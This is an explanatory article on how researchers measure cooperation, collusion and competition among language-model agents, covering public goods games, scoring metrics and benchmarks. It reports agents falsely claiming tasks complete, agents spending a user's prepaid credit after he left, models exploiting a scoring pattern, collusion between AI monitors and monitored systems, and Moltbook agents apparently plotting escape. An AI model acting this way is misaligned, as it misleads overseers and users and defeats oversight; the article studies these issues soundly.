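# Measuring how language-model agents cooperate and compete in groups online

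## What counts as cooperating or competing when several agents interact?

A language-model agent is a large language model given a goal, tools and a memory so that it can act over many steps instead of answering a single question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model plus a harness, the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, calls its tools, tracks the task and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing without a person at each step.

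An agent that shops, books or writes code for one person will eventually encounter agents that work for other people. Each agent is a party, meaning an actor with its own goal or its own user to serve. An interaction is multi-party when three or more parties meet and each one's choices affect the others' results. Developers have mostly tested their models alone, a practice that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) criticised. A year later, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the hundreds of benchmarks that popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026 dealt with multi-agent systems.

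Measuring cooperation requires deciding what counts as cooperating, which depends first on how far the parties' interests agree.

### Teams, contests and mixed motives

All members of a team with one goal prefer the same outcomes. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes an example called the Virtual Biotech, a mock drug-discovery company that James Zou's group at Stanford built out of agents. A boss agent assigns work to ten types of scientist agent, and a critic looks for their mistakes. None of them gains if another fails. But agents that want the same thing can also have opposing interests, as when two want a prize that only one can win.

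Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues ran a small driving experiment on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. They trained one copy on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. Both drivers had the same goal of letting the vehicle through, but the mixed pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. In a pure team game, no agent has a reason to hold back, so van Duijn and colleagues attribute any failure there to a lack of ability. Where interests diverge, the same failure could also come from self-interest, and an observer cannot easily tell which it was.

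The other extreme is a contest with one winner. In a two-player contest such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses, so they have nothing to cooperate about. With a third player, if A's gain is always a loss for both B and C, then B and C gain and lose together, which gives them a reason to join forces against A. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues concluded in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that pure conflict hardly exists outside two-player games.

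Everything between these extremes is mixed-motive: the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the mixture as

$$u_i = \alpha_i v_i^{\text{self}} + (1-\alpha_i)\, v^{\text{col}}$$

where $u_i$ is what party $i$ tries to increase, $v_i^{\text{self}}$ its private payoff, $v^{\text{col}}$ a payoff that the whole group shares, and $\alpha_i$ a weight between 0 and 1. If every $\alpha_i$ is 0, the group is a team. Most real-world interactions lie in the mixed region, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out, yet the best-known results of multi-agent research came from two-player games of pure conflict, which are easier to analyse and to benchmark. Dafoe and colleagues put a rough number on the imbalance by following citations. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement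 learning sent about 10 to 15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict; economics papers sent 2%.

### Social dilemmas and the public goods game

Among mixed-motive situations, researchers study the social dilemma most closely. In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This suits the user, but if everyone's assistant does it, nobody can find a table.

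The standard model for two players is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, that is, refuse to cooperate; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the partner does, defecting pays 1 more. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. In symbols, choices $s^*$ form an equilibrium if

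$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i$, where $s_{-i}$ stands for the choices of all the others. The definition concerns stability and has nothing to do with merit. Group welfare, the sum of all parties' payoffs, is 2 at this equilibrium and 4 under mutual cooperation. "Welfare" here means only how far the parties get what they are after, which may have little to do with anyone's wellbeing.

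For groups, the usual model is the public goods game, "a cornerstone of experimental economics" in the words of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026). Each of $N$ players starts with an endowment $e$ and pays some part of it, $c_i$, into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor $r$ and divides it equally among all the players, whoever paid. Player $i$ ends up with

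$$u_i = e - c_i + \frac{r}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

A player who puts one unit in the pot gets back $r/N$, its share of the multiplied unit, and the group as a whole receives $r$. When $r$ is between 1 and $N$, each contribution therefore gives the group a net gain and the contributor a net loss.

If three players with $e = 1$ and $r = 1.5$ each contribute either everything or nothing, their payoffs are the same as those Tewolde and colleagues set for their agents.

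| Players who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

If all three players contribute, the pot of 3 grows to 4.5 and each player gets 1.5. If one player keeps its unit, the other two units grow to 3 and each player's share is 1. The player who held back also has the unit it kept, for a total of 2, while the two contributors end up with 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed. Taking a share of what others contribute while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding. At every step down the table, the player who stops contributing gains 0.5 and the group loses 0.5. Holding back is therefore each player's best choice whatever the others do, and the only Nash equilibrium is the bottom row, where nobody contributes and each player has 1.

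Unlike a public good, a common-pool resource exists from the start, and its users deplete it by taking from it. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to a limit of 100. The fishers can catch 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. If they catch 60, the remaining 40 grow back only to 80. Catching another 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake. Overfishing therefore leaves a group with fewer fish in later months, whereas a group that fails to fund a public good can start afresh in the next round. GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, has agents manage such a lake, a shared pasture and an allowance for industrial pollution. Hammond and colleagues note that when one agent in such a dilemma starts to take too much, others often respond by taking more.

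### Intention, action and result

People use "cooperation" to mean an intention (the agent means to help the others), a pattern of actions (it contributes, shares, keeps agreements) or a good result (the group does well). Researchers' definitions also differ. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, cooperation is an action, a move labeled C. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* defines the aim of its field by a result, high joint welfare in social dilemmas.

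An agent can cooperate without caring about the others. Tewolde and colleagues changed their games so that cooperation could be in a player's interest, for instance by letting players sign contracts, and then examined the reasoning that the models wrote before choosing. The models based most decisions at least partly on their own payoff. Counting contributions does not distinguish an agent that contributes because a contract rewards it from one that cares how the others fare. Their contributions would differ only if the contract lapsed.

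Agents that mean to cooperate can also fail, like the two drivers who pulled over to different sides. An agent can also understand how to cooperate but not do it. In a study that van Duijn and colleagues review, the older model GPT-4 played a two-player game where the fair solution is to take turns. It could predict the alternating pattern when experimenters asked about it, but it still chose its preferred option every round.

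Intention is the hardest of the three to establish. Hammond and colleagues observe that it may make little sense to speak of simple trading algorithms as intending to collude. A language model can write out its reasoning, but that text is also output and may not match what produced the choice. Agents' reports of their results need checking too. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a two-week laboratory trial in which agents several times reported a task as complete when the state of the computer system showed otherwise.

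A group's overall level of cooperation can also hide how its individual members behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) had agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly on the same networks of neighbours that an earlier experiment had used for people, then compared overall cooperation and individual behaviour separately with the human results. As the title indicates, agents that match people's overall level of cooperation do not necessarily match how individuals behave. For these reasons, most studies score both what agents did and how the group fared, though their methods vary considerably, and make only cautious claims about motives.

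### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

A result that is good for the group can be bad for everybody else. Suppose three sellers offer the same product, which costs 4 to make. Twenty buyers would each pay up to 10 for one, and ten more would pay up to 6. At a price of 5, all thirty buy. The sellers earn a total profit of 30, and the buyers gain 110, the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay. If the sellers instead hold the price at 8, ten buyers drop out, the sellers' profit rises to 80, and the buyers' gain falls to 40.

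The sellers have solved a social dilemma among themselves. Each could have won customers by undercutting the other two, but all three would have lost if everyone had done so, and all three kept their prices up. Their group welfare rose from 30 to 80, while the total for sellers and buyers together fell from 140 to 120. This is collusion, cooperation among some parties at the expense of others, and researchers have found signs of it in pricing algorithms much simpler than language models. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on agents in simulated markets, follows earlier work in calling the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem". Telling them apart requires looking at who else is harmed as well as at how the sellers behave.

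Markets are the classic case, but the concern also applies to AI safety. Several proposals for controlling AI systems use one system to check another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these may fail if the two systems work together. Dafoe and colleagues had earlier made the general point that the skills agents use to cooperate also help them exclude others. A high cooperation score is therefore desirable only if the cooperation does not harm those left out.

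### Where researchers observe agents

The oldest setting is the abstract game. Researchers have tested computer programs in such games since around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised two tournaments. He invited people to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players scored 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0. Every program played against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's last move, won both.

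Abstract games give the researcher almost complete control, and others can repeat them decades later. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the entries' surviving code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs and a rival by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so the original tournament could have had a different winner by chance. The original set of entries also happened to suit Tit for Tat especially well. Every match was between two players, so retaliation affected only the player who had defected. In the three-player public goods game, a player who withholds its contribution to punish a free-rider also reduces the other contributor's payoff by 0.5.

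This control makes the games unlike anything an agent does for a user. The instructions state the payoffs, which seldom happens in real life, and the prisoner's dilemma is very likely in language models' training data. Simulated markets are somewhat more realistic, although an equation takes the place of buyers. In a Cournot market, the kind that *Institutional AI* uses, each seller chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The experimenter knows the costs and the demand, and can calculate what full competition or a perfect cartel would yield.

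Agents working in shared software use real tools to send email, edit files or change a calendar that others also use. They can therefore do things that no payoff table would include. Science News reports that the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a technology company staffed by agents in the summer of 2025, and that after he logged off from one meeting, they kept planning a company outing until they had used up his $30 of prepaid credit. The researcher can still read the logs and restore the files. But the payoffs are not fixed in advance, so someone must decide how to score a wasted budget or a missed meeting. Repeat runs may also differ widely, since a small change in one agent's message affects everything that follows.

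On the live internet, agents interact with real strangers, their actions have real consequences, and researchers control very little. Around 200,000 verified agents joined Moltbook, a social network for agents that drew wide attention when it opened in late January 2026. Some of them appeared to have founded a religion and to be plotting an escape from human control. People later claimed to have written some of the most alarming posts themselves, and in many cases a human owner had told an agent to scam or hack the others. A count of hostile acts on such a site therefore partly measures human behavior.

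## How is a group's conduct turned into scores?

When agents play an abstract game, the experimenter has a complete record of what each one contributed and received. Researchers reduce this record to a few scores, and a group can do well on one score and poorly on another.

Suppose four players each hold 10 units in a public goods game with $r = 2$. Three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The pot of 30 doubles to 60 and is split equally, so each contributor finishes with 15. The free-rider receives the same share and still has its original 10 units, so it finishes with 25.

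### Five ways to score a game

The simplest score is the contribution rate, the share of the players' units that went into the pot:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i} c_i}{N e}$$

Here it is 30/40, or 75%. In games with only two moves, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent is the cooperation rate, the share of cooperative moves. Both describe the agents' actions but not the results.

Normalised group welfare describes the result. It places the sum of all payoffs, $U$, on a scale between a baseline and the best possible total:

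$$W = \frac{U - U_{\text{base}}}{U_{\text{best}} - U_{\text{base}}}$$

The four players would have 40 units in total if nobody contributed and 80 if everybody contributed everything. They actually have 70, so $W = (70-40)/(80-40) = 0.75$. This equals the contribution rate $C$, as it always does in this game, because each unit contributed adds $r - 1$ units to the group's total. The two scores can differ when contributions can be wasted. For example, if a project needs 20 units and any surplus buys nothing, a group that pays in 30 has a higher contribution rate but lower welfare than one that pays in 20.

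For a common-pool resource such as the lake of fish, researchers often report survival time, the first period $t$ in which the stock $S_t$ falls to some minimum:

$$T = \min\{t : S_t \le S_{\min}\}$$

If the minimum stock is zero, the fishers who took 60 tonnes a month have a survival time of 3. A group whose stock never falls that low scores the full length of the test. GovSim, the test built around such a lake, uses this score. Survival time doesn't account for the catch, so fishers who take 10 tonnes a month score the same as those who take 50, though they have far less to eat.

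None of these scores records who got what. If each of the four players had contributed 7.5 units, the contribution rate and welfare would again be 0.75, but everyone would have 17.5. The Jain index, which comes from research on sharing the capacity of computer networks, measures how equal the payoffs are:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i u_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i u_i^2}$$

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when all payoffs are equal and $1/N$ when one of $N$ players has everything. For payoffs of 15, 15, 15 and 25, it is 4,900/5,200, or about 0.94. That is close to the score for perfect equality, even though the free-rider earned two-thirds more than each of the other players.

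| Players who contribute everything | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Contribution rate and normalised welfare | Jain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When nobody cooperates, the players are equally poor, so the index is as high as when everybody cooperates. It is informative only alongside a measure of welfare.

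Contests between models need a rating for each player, and a game with several players produces a finishing order instead of one winner and one loser. The Plackett-Luce model gives each player $i$ a strength $w_i > 0$ and treats the finishing order as a series of draws. A player's chance of coming first is its strength divided by the sum of all strengths. The model then removes that player and repeats the draw among the rest for second place, and so on. The probability of the order $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_N$ is

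$$P(i_1, \dots, i_N) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \frac{w_{i_k}}{\sum_{m=k}^{N} w_{i_m}}$$

If one player has strength 3 and three others have strength 1, the strong player comes first with probability 3/6, or 1/2. The chance that it comes first and the others follow in one particular order is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/12. To estimate players' strengths, analysts collect finishing orders from many games and look for the values that make those orders most probable. Agent Island, a multi-player contest between language models, rates its players this way.

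A ranking by payoff puts the free-rider first in the four-player game. Everyone receives the same share of the pot, so ranking players by payoff reverses their order by contribution. Over many such games, the model that contributed least would get the highest rating. A finishing order also leaves out the size of the payoffs. In the row with one contributor, the three free-riders finish ahead of the contributor with 15 each, but all four players earn less than if everyone had contributed.

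### Who fills the other seats

The same score can mean different things depending on who else is playing. For example, an agent might follow a simple strategy of always contributing its 10 units, or one of always keeping them.

In self-play, copies of one model or strategy fill every seat. Players in a group of four contributors earn 20 each, and players in a group of four free-riders earn 10 each, so contributing looks twice as good. Self-play shows what would happen if everybody used the same model. It can make a model look better than it is when all the copies interpret a situation the same way, as the simulated drivers did until they were trained on different rules.

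Cross-play measures how each model or strategy performs in a group with different ones. With three contributors and one free-rider, the free-rider earns 25 and each contributor earns 15, whereas in self-play contributors earn more than free-riders. Axelrod's tournaments were mostly cross-play, with two players per game. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with group size. If a model can appear more than once in a group, ten models can form 55 pairs and 715 groups of four.

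An experimenter can compare models under identical conditions by placing one tested agent at a time in a fixed background population. Among three contributors, a tested contributor earns 20 units and a tested free-rider earns 25. Among three free-riders, they earn 5 and 10. In both groups, free-riding earns the agent 5 more units than contributing and reduces the other three players' combined earnings by 15. The design therefore separates an agent's own gain from its effect on others, though only for the kinds of partner the experimenter chose. The Concordia contest for language-model agents used this type of design.

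The last comparison replaces the separate agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user. A competent coordinator would contribute all 40 units and reach a total of 80, compared with 70 for the group with a free-rider. The group loses the other 10 units because its agents decide separately. If the coordinator also reached only 70, the shortfall would come from the task or the model's ability. MAMUBench, a test of agents that serve different users, makes this comparison. A coordinator usually also sees what each user would otherwise tell only their own agent, so part of its advantage may come from better information.

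### When success and cooperation come apart

In the public goods game, the result of cooperation can be calculated from how much the players cooperate. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which the result doesn't have to follow from cooperation. Moral hazard is an economics term for situations in which one party bears the burden of effort that mainly benefits others, who can't easily observe it.

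Each of two agents has a list of options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which. In the first stage, an agent either answers an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pays 0.10 to look up the unsafe option in its partner's list. An agent that made this query can then post a warning on a shared board. Finally, each agent chooses from its own list. The right choice is the safe option with the highest value, and the team succeeds only if every agent gets it right. The score for an episode is

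$$R = 0.35\,\bar{L} + 0.15\,\bar{F} + 0.50\,T - 0.10\,\bar{Q}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the share of agents that earned the easy reward, $\bar{F}$ the share whose final choice was right, $T$ is 1 if the team succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{Q}$ is the share that queried. $R$ is also the agents' average payoff, so it serves as a measure of welfare.

If both agents query and use the warnings, each gets 0.55. If neither queries and both then choose wrongly, each gets 0.35. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50, so the average is 0.20, lower than if neither had queried. On a normalised scale where 0 means neither queries and 1 means both do, the group scores −0.75 when only one agent queries, even though half of its agents cooperated.

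Malenfant ran eighteen models and recorded each stage separately. These are some of the results, averaged over repeated runs:

| Model | Agents that queried | Agents that received a correct warning and chose correctly | Team success | Agents with valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 77.8% | 100.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% | 44.4% |
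| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.9% | 11.2% | 1.2% | 87.5% |
| Random choice | 55.8% | 6.1% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

OLMo-7B, a small open model, paid for the information far more often than Muse Spark 1.1 but almost never turned it into a success. If we judged it by team success alone, it would look like a model that refuses to cooperate. Random choice beat OLMo-7B, ten other open models and Fable 5, because the highest-value option in the standard version of the game is always unsafe. An agent that gets no warning and sensibly picks the best-looking option therefore always fails, while a random pick is sometimes right.

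The last column also matters because when an agent's first move did not follow the required format, the scoring program recorded it as a decision not to query. Some of the apparent lack of cooperation in the figures for Muse Spark 1.1 therefore comes from formatting errors.

The largest gap appeared after Malenfant optimised the instructions with GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. With the new instructions, Muse Spark 1.1 went from 22.2% team success to 100%, while its rate of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. It was exploiting a pattern in the game by treating the most valuable option as unsafe and taking the next one. Two agents that do this can also collect the easy reward, scoring 1.00 each, far above the 0.55 for cooperating. Success under the same instructions fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed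 it. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 100% success with three different sets of instructions, always querying under one and almost never under the other two.

A query rate, even a steady one, does not measure whether the queries helped. Malenfant devised another training method, CREDIT, that rewards a query only if the group ends up better off than it would have without one. Claude Opus 4.8 then queried and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. But its queries improved on the best alternative 100% of the time in the standard version, 25% without the pattern and 0% with the pattern reversed. In the reversed version, the unsafe option is also the least valuable, so an agent would avoid it even without a warning.

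In larger groups, the team reward still required every agent to be right, so small error rates added up. In groups of ten, GPT-5.6 Sol queried 96.0% of the time and the whole group succeeded in 68.9% of episodes, close to the 66.5% expected if ten independent agents were each right 96% of the time. Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 never succeeded in groups of ten. Nemotron queried about as often as it had with one partner (43.8%, compared with 36.7%), but Opus's query rate fell from 90.0% with one partner to 14.7%, as it took the easy reward instead.

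Opus's retreat made sense in terms of its own payoff. A query pays only if all the other agents are likely enough to query too. If each of them does so independently with the same probability, that probability must be at least

$$p^* = \left(\frac{0.35 + 0.10}{0.50}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

which is 90% in a pair and about 98.8% in a group of ten. By the same arithmetic, the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at 96.0%, cooperated slightly more than self-interest would justify.

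Malenfant also tested models against a scripted partner, a background population of one. The partner always queried and always used the information well, while the experiment varied the price of a query and the tested agent's share of the team reward. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would query when its share exceeded 0.35 plus the price. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at almost exactly that threshold, with an average error of 0.013. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying cost it money, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. It had queried only 26.7% of the time in self-play, where a query could easily bring no benefit. Fable 5 can therefore rank among the most cooperative models or the least, depending on the experiment's design.

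Welfare is a third quantity. Malenfant ran two of the small models through a set of standard games, including one in which players must jointly fund a public good up to a set level. Before any optimisation, OLMo-7B funded it in every episode, but normalised welfare was only 66.7%. In a similar game it reached the required level 96.1% of the time, but always by contributing more than was needed. In a common-pool game it succeeded in 99.7% of episodes but used the resource efficiently in only 1.8%. CREDIT raised efficient use to 29.4%, but success fell to 58.6%.

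### Milestones and a model as judge

Tasks such as writing software or a research proposal have no payoff table. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, divided each task into milestones and had a language model watch the agents' work, record which milestones they reached and note who had contributed. If agent $j$ contributed to $n_j$ of the $M$ milestones, the group's score is

$$\text{KPI} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j$$

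(KPI stands for "key performance indicator".) This formula gives agents a lower score when they divide up the work. A single agent that reaches all five milestones of a task scores 1, but four agents that finish the same task with one agent working on each milestone score 5/20, or 0.25. When Zhu and colleagues compared teams of one, three, five and seven agents on research tasks, the score fell as the teams grew. They attributed this to the greater complexity of working together, but an efficient division of labour would also have lowered the score.

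A separate task score measures the quality of the final product, using fixed rules for programming and a model's judgement for research proposals. A model also reads the agents' messages and plans and gives each a mark out of five, and the coordination score is the average of the two marks. Zhu and colleagues tested five models, all from before 2025 and now outdated, so their ranking is of historical interest only. Their results are still useful as evidence that the two scores are only loosely related. The same model led on both scores in only two of the six scenarios. When the agents built structures in the video game Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B had the best coordination score of the five, 75.0 out of 100, and the worst task score, 0.21. On the programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini had the best task score and the worst coordination score.

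Those two, a bargaining game and Werewolf, involve competition. In Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, werewolves secretly kill villagers at night, and by day all the players debate and vote on whom to expel. The tested model played the villagers and GPT-4o always played the werewolves, so this is a background-population design. The score for a full game is the number of surviving villagers minus the number of surviving werewolves. In a shorter version covering one day and night, the villagers earn points for specific achievements, such as 2 for voting out a werewolf and 1 for keeping alive the seer, who can discover other players' roles.

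Zhu and colleagues scored only the villagers because villagers have to cooperate to win, while werewolves can do well on their own. The competitive scenario is therefore mostly another test of teamwork, but against an opponent, and it does not measure skill at deception. Human annotators checked the judge's marks for coordination only on Werewolf. For one model, their average mark for communication differed from the judge's by 0.61 on the five-point scale.

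### Looking at the attempts behind a score

*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) measures cooperation using conditions that a program can check, rather than a model's assessment of the conversation, which is a weak guide to whether the agents worked together. In one of its two environments, agents gather resources and make tools in a simulated world, working up from wood through stone, coal and iron to diamond. The more valuable resources require several agents to stand close enough (spatial), act at the same moment (temporal) and have the right tools (dependency). When an attempt fails, the log records which condition the agents missed and by how much.

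The researchers compared agents that worked independently with agents under a leader and agents that discussed their plans in a fixed order, one after the other. All the agents had the same goal and a limited amount of real time, so talking used up time for acting. These are the averages over five runs for teams of three agents running on GPT-5.4:

| | Independent | With a leader | Discussion in order |
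|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 809.0 | 266.8 | 181.6 |
| Steps completed | 99.8 | 68.2 | 54.2 |
| Score per step | 8.22 | 3.96 | 3.37 |
| Messages sent | 0 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| Average shortfall in required tools | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The agents that talked made fewer attempts without the right tools and got much less done. Lost time explains only part of the lower output, since the team with a leader completed about a third fewer steps but its score fell by two-thirds. In the ordered discussion, Yang and colleagues saw agents follow whoever spoke first and become slower to move on to more valuable resources. Agents that stick to easy resources also have few conditions to violate, which may account for some of the improvement in the last row. In the extreme case, a team of six in ordered discussion had no shortfall in tools but scored 34.6, compared with 691.4 for six agents that exchanged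 no messages.

The scores varied widely between runs. For the independent team of three, the standard deviation was 405.8, about half the average. Having a leader didn't always lower scores. Six agents on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini averaged 141.8 with a leader and 86.8 without one, although teams of three on that model did much better without a leader.

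## How far do results with one partner carry over to groups?

An agent that follows the same rule with one partner and with nine can get very different results. Several things that keep two parties cooperating weaken as more join, and some problems arise only with three or more.

### What a third party changes

In a public goods game with a group, unlike a two-player game, withholding a contribution to punish a free-rider also hurts the other contributors, and a larger group has more of them. Suppose ten players have one unit each and the multiplier is $r = 1.5$, so that each unit in the pot returns 0.15 to every player. If nine contribute and one doesn't, the free-rider gets 2.35 and the contributors get 1.35 each. A contributor who retaliates by keeping its unit takes 0.15 from the free-rider and from each of the eight other contributors, and gains 0.85 itself. The free-rider still gets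 2.20, compared with the 1.50 it would get if everyone contributed. Six of the nine contributors would have to withhold their units before the free-rider got less than 1.50.

In a group, a player who retaliates by holding back contributions looks like another free-rider. With two players, a shortfall in the pot has only one possible culprit, but with ten players who see only the total, it could be any of the other nine. Publishing every contribution shows who held back but not why, so a player who arrives late or forgets earlier rounds still can't tell the original offender from the one who retaliated.

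Groups can also split into a majority and the agents it excludes. Suppose three agents divide 12 units by majority vote. Two of them can take 6 each and leave the third with nothing. The excluded agent can then offer one of the pair 7 units and keep 5, which leaves both of them better off. Whoever is now left out can make a counter-offer, and for any division there is another that two of the three agents would prefer. With two agents, a majority needs both of them, so a single-partner test can show how hard an agent bargains but not whether it will exclude someone.

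Dividing up work also gets harder as groups grow. If each agent must take a different task and all choose at random without talking, two agents succeed half the time, three succeed 22% of the time, and ten succeed about once in 2,800 attempts. Talking helps, but larger groups have more messages to handle. Two agents have one private channel between them, while ten have 45. If every agent writes to every other once a round, the number of messages rises from 2 to 90, and each agent has nine to read before it can act.

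### How likely must another round be?

Players who meet repeatedly can respond to what others did earlier, which may make cooperation worthwhile. This works best if nobody knows which round is the last, since nobody can punish a defection in the final round. Tewolde and colleagues therefore use a standard method in which another round follows each one with probability $\delta$, called the continuation probability.

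Take the public goods game with an endowment of 1, and suppose that all players contribute until somebody holds back, after which nobody ever contributes again. A player who always contributes gets $r$ in each round. If it holds back once, it gets $1 + r(N-1)/N$ in that round, a gain of $1 - r/N$. In every later round it gets 1 instead of $r$, a loss of $r - 1$. The expected number of later rounds is $\delta/(1-\delta)$, so contributing is the better choice if

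$$(r-1)\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 1 - \frac{r}{N}$$

Solving for $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{(r-1)N}{r(N-1)}$$

Below this value, no other threat can keep everyone contributing either. A player can always keep its unit and get 1, so the others have no way to push it any lower. For $r = 1.5$, the thresholds are as follows:

| Players | One-time gain from holding back | Lowest continuation probability | Average length of such a game |
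|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.5 rounds |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 2.7 rounds |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |

A pair can sustain cooperation in a game that is too short for a group of ten to do so. With $\delta = 0.4$, for example, the threat is strong enough to sustain cooperation between two players but not among three.

Group size raises the threshold here only because the multiplier stays at 1.5, so each player's share of a contributed unit shrinks from 0.75 with two players to 0.15 with ten. With some public goods, such as shared software, one person's use doesn't leave less for the others. If each contributed unit gives every player 0.75 regardless of group size, the threshold falls from 0.33 with two players to 0.17 with three and 0.04 with ten, because players in a larger group have more to lose if cooperation ends. An experimenter who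 adds players therefore has to decide whether to hold the multiplier or each player's return constant, and that choice can reverse the effect of group size.

### The effect of occasional errors

The threshold also assumes that nobody makes mistakes, but language models do, for instance by misreading the rules or answering in the wrong format. Suppose each of the other players means to contribute in every round but fails to 5% of the time, independently of the others. A player with one partner then sees full cooperation in 95% of rounds, while a player with nine partners sees it in $0.95^9$, or 63%.

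If a single missing contribution ends cooperation for good, a group would collapse much sooner than a pair, even if every individual is equally reliable. On average, a lone partner makes its first error in round 20, while the first error among nine others comes before round 3.

The group could forgive one missing contribution per round. At least eight of the nine other members contribute in 93% of rounds, which makes them almost as reliable as a single partner. But a deliberate free-rider could then never contribute, and the group would respond only when another member also failed to contribute by mistake, in about 37% of rounds.

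### When copies make the same choice

Copies of one model may not err independently. If ten copies always erred together, they would all cooperate in 95% of rounds, as often as a single partner does, but none would cooperate in the other 5%. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a collapse of this sort from its experiments in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total rewards.

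Acting alike also causes trouble when agents need to do different things. In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game, 30 agents running the same model came online together, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". If the other 12 names were all different, two agents picked at random from the 30 would have chosen the same name about 35% of the time. A test with two agents would probably have missed the problem, which was almost certain to appear in the full group.

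The most wasteful example was a queue for jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. A single program like this would have got its owner served sooner, but when every agent ran one, the volume of requests became the main obstacle to getting a job accepted.

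Agents in a group can duplicate each other's work and mistakes even when they can communicate. Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents working on similar projects also ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

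These are striking examples, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the simultaneous defection occurred or what mixed groups did in the same games. It also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

### The same models in pairs and in teams

Acting alike can also help, since two agents that need to make the same choice may succeed without communicating if they reason identically. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well copies of a model do this when they can't communicate and play only once. They told each copy that the others ran on the same model, gave it the payoffs and asked it to maximise its own reward. They ran about 53,000 games and rotated the labels on the options, so that a habit of picking the first option listed wouldn't look like coordination.

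The scores compare the players' total payoff with a Nash equilibrium of the game. Suppose two players want to choose the same option, but one prefers A and the other B. If they match, one gets 3 and the other 2. If they don't, both get nothing. In the equilibrium where each picks at random but favours its preferred option, each gets 1.2 on average, and this total of 2.4 is scored as 0. Matching, with a total of 5, scores 1, and failing to match scores −1. If two copies of a model reason the same way and each insists on its own favourite, they fail to match and get the worst possible score.

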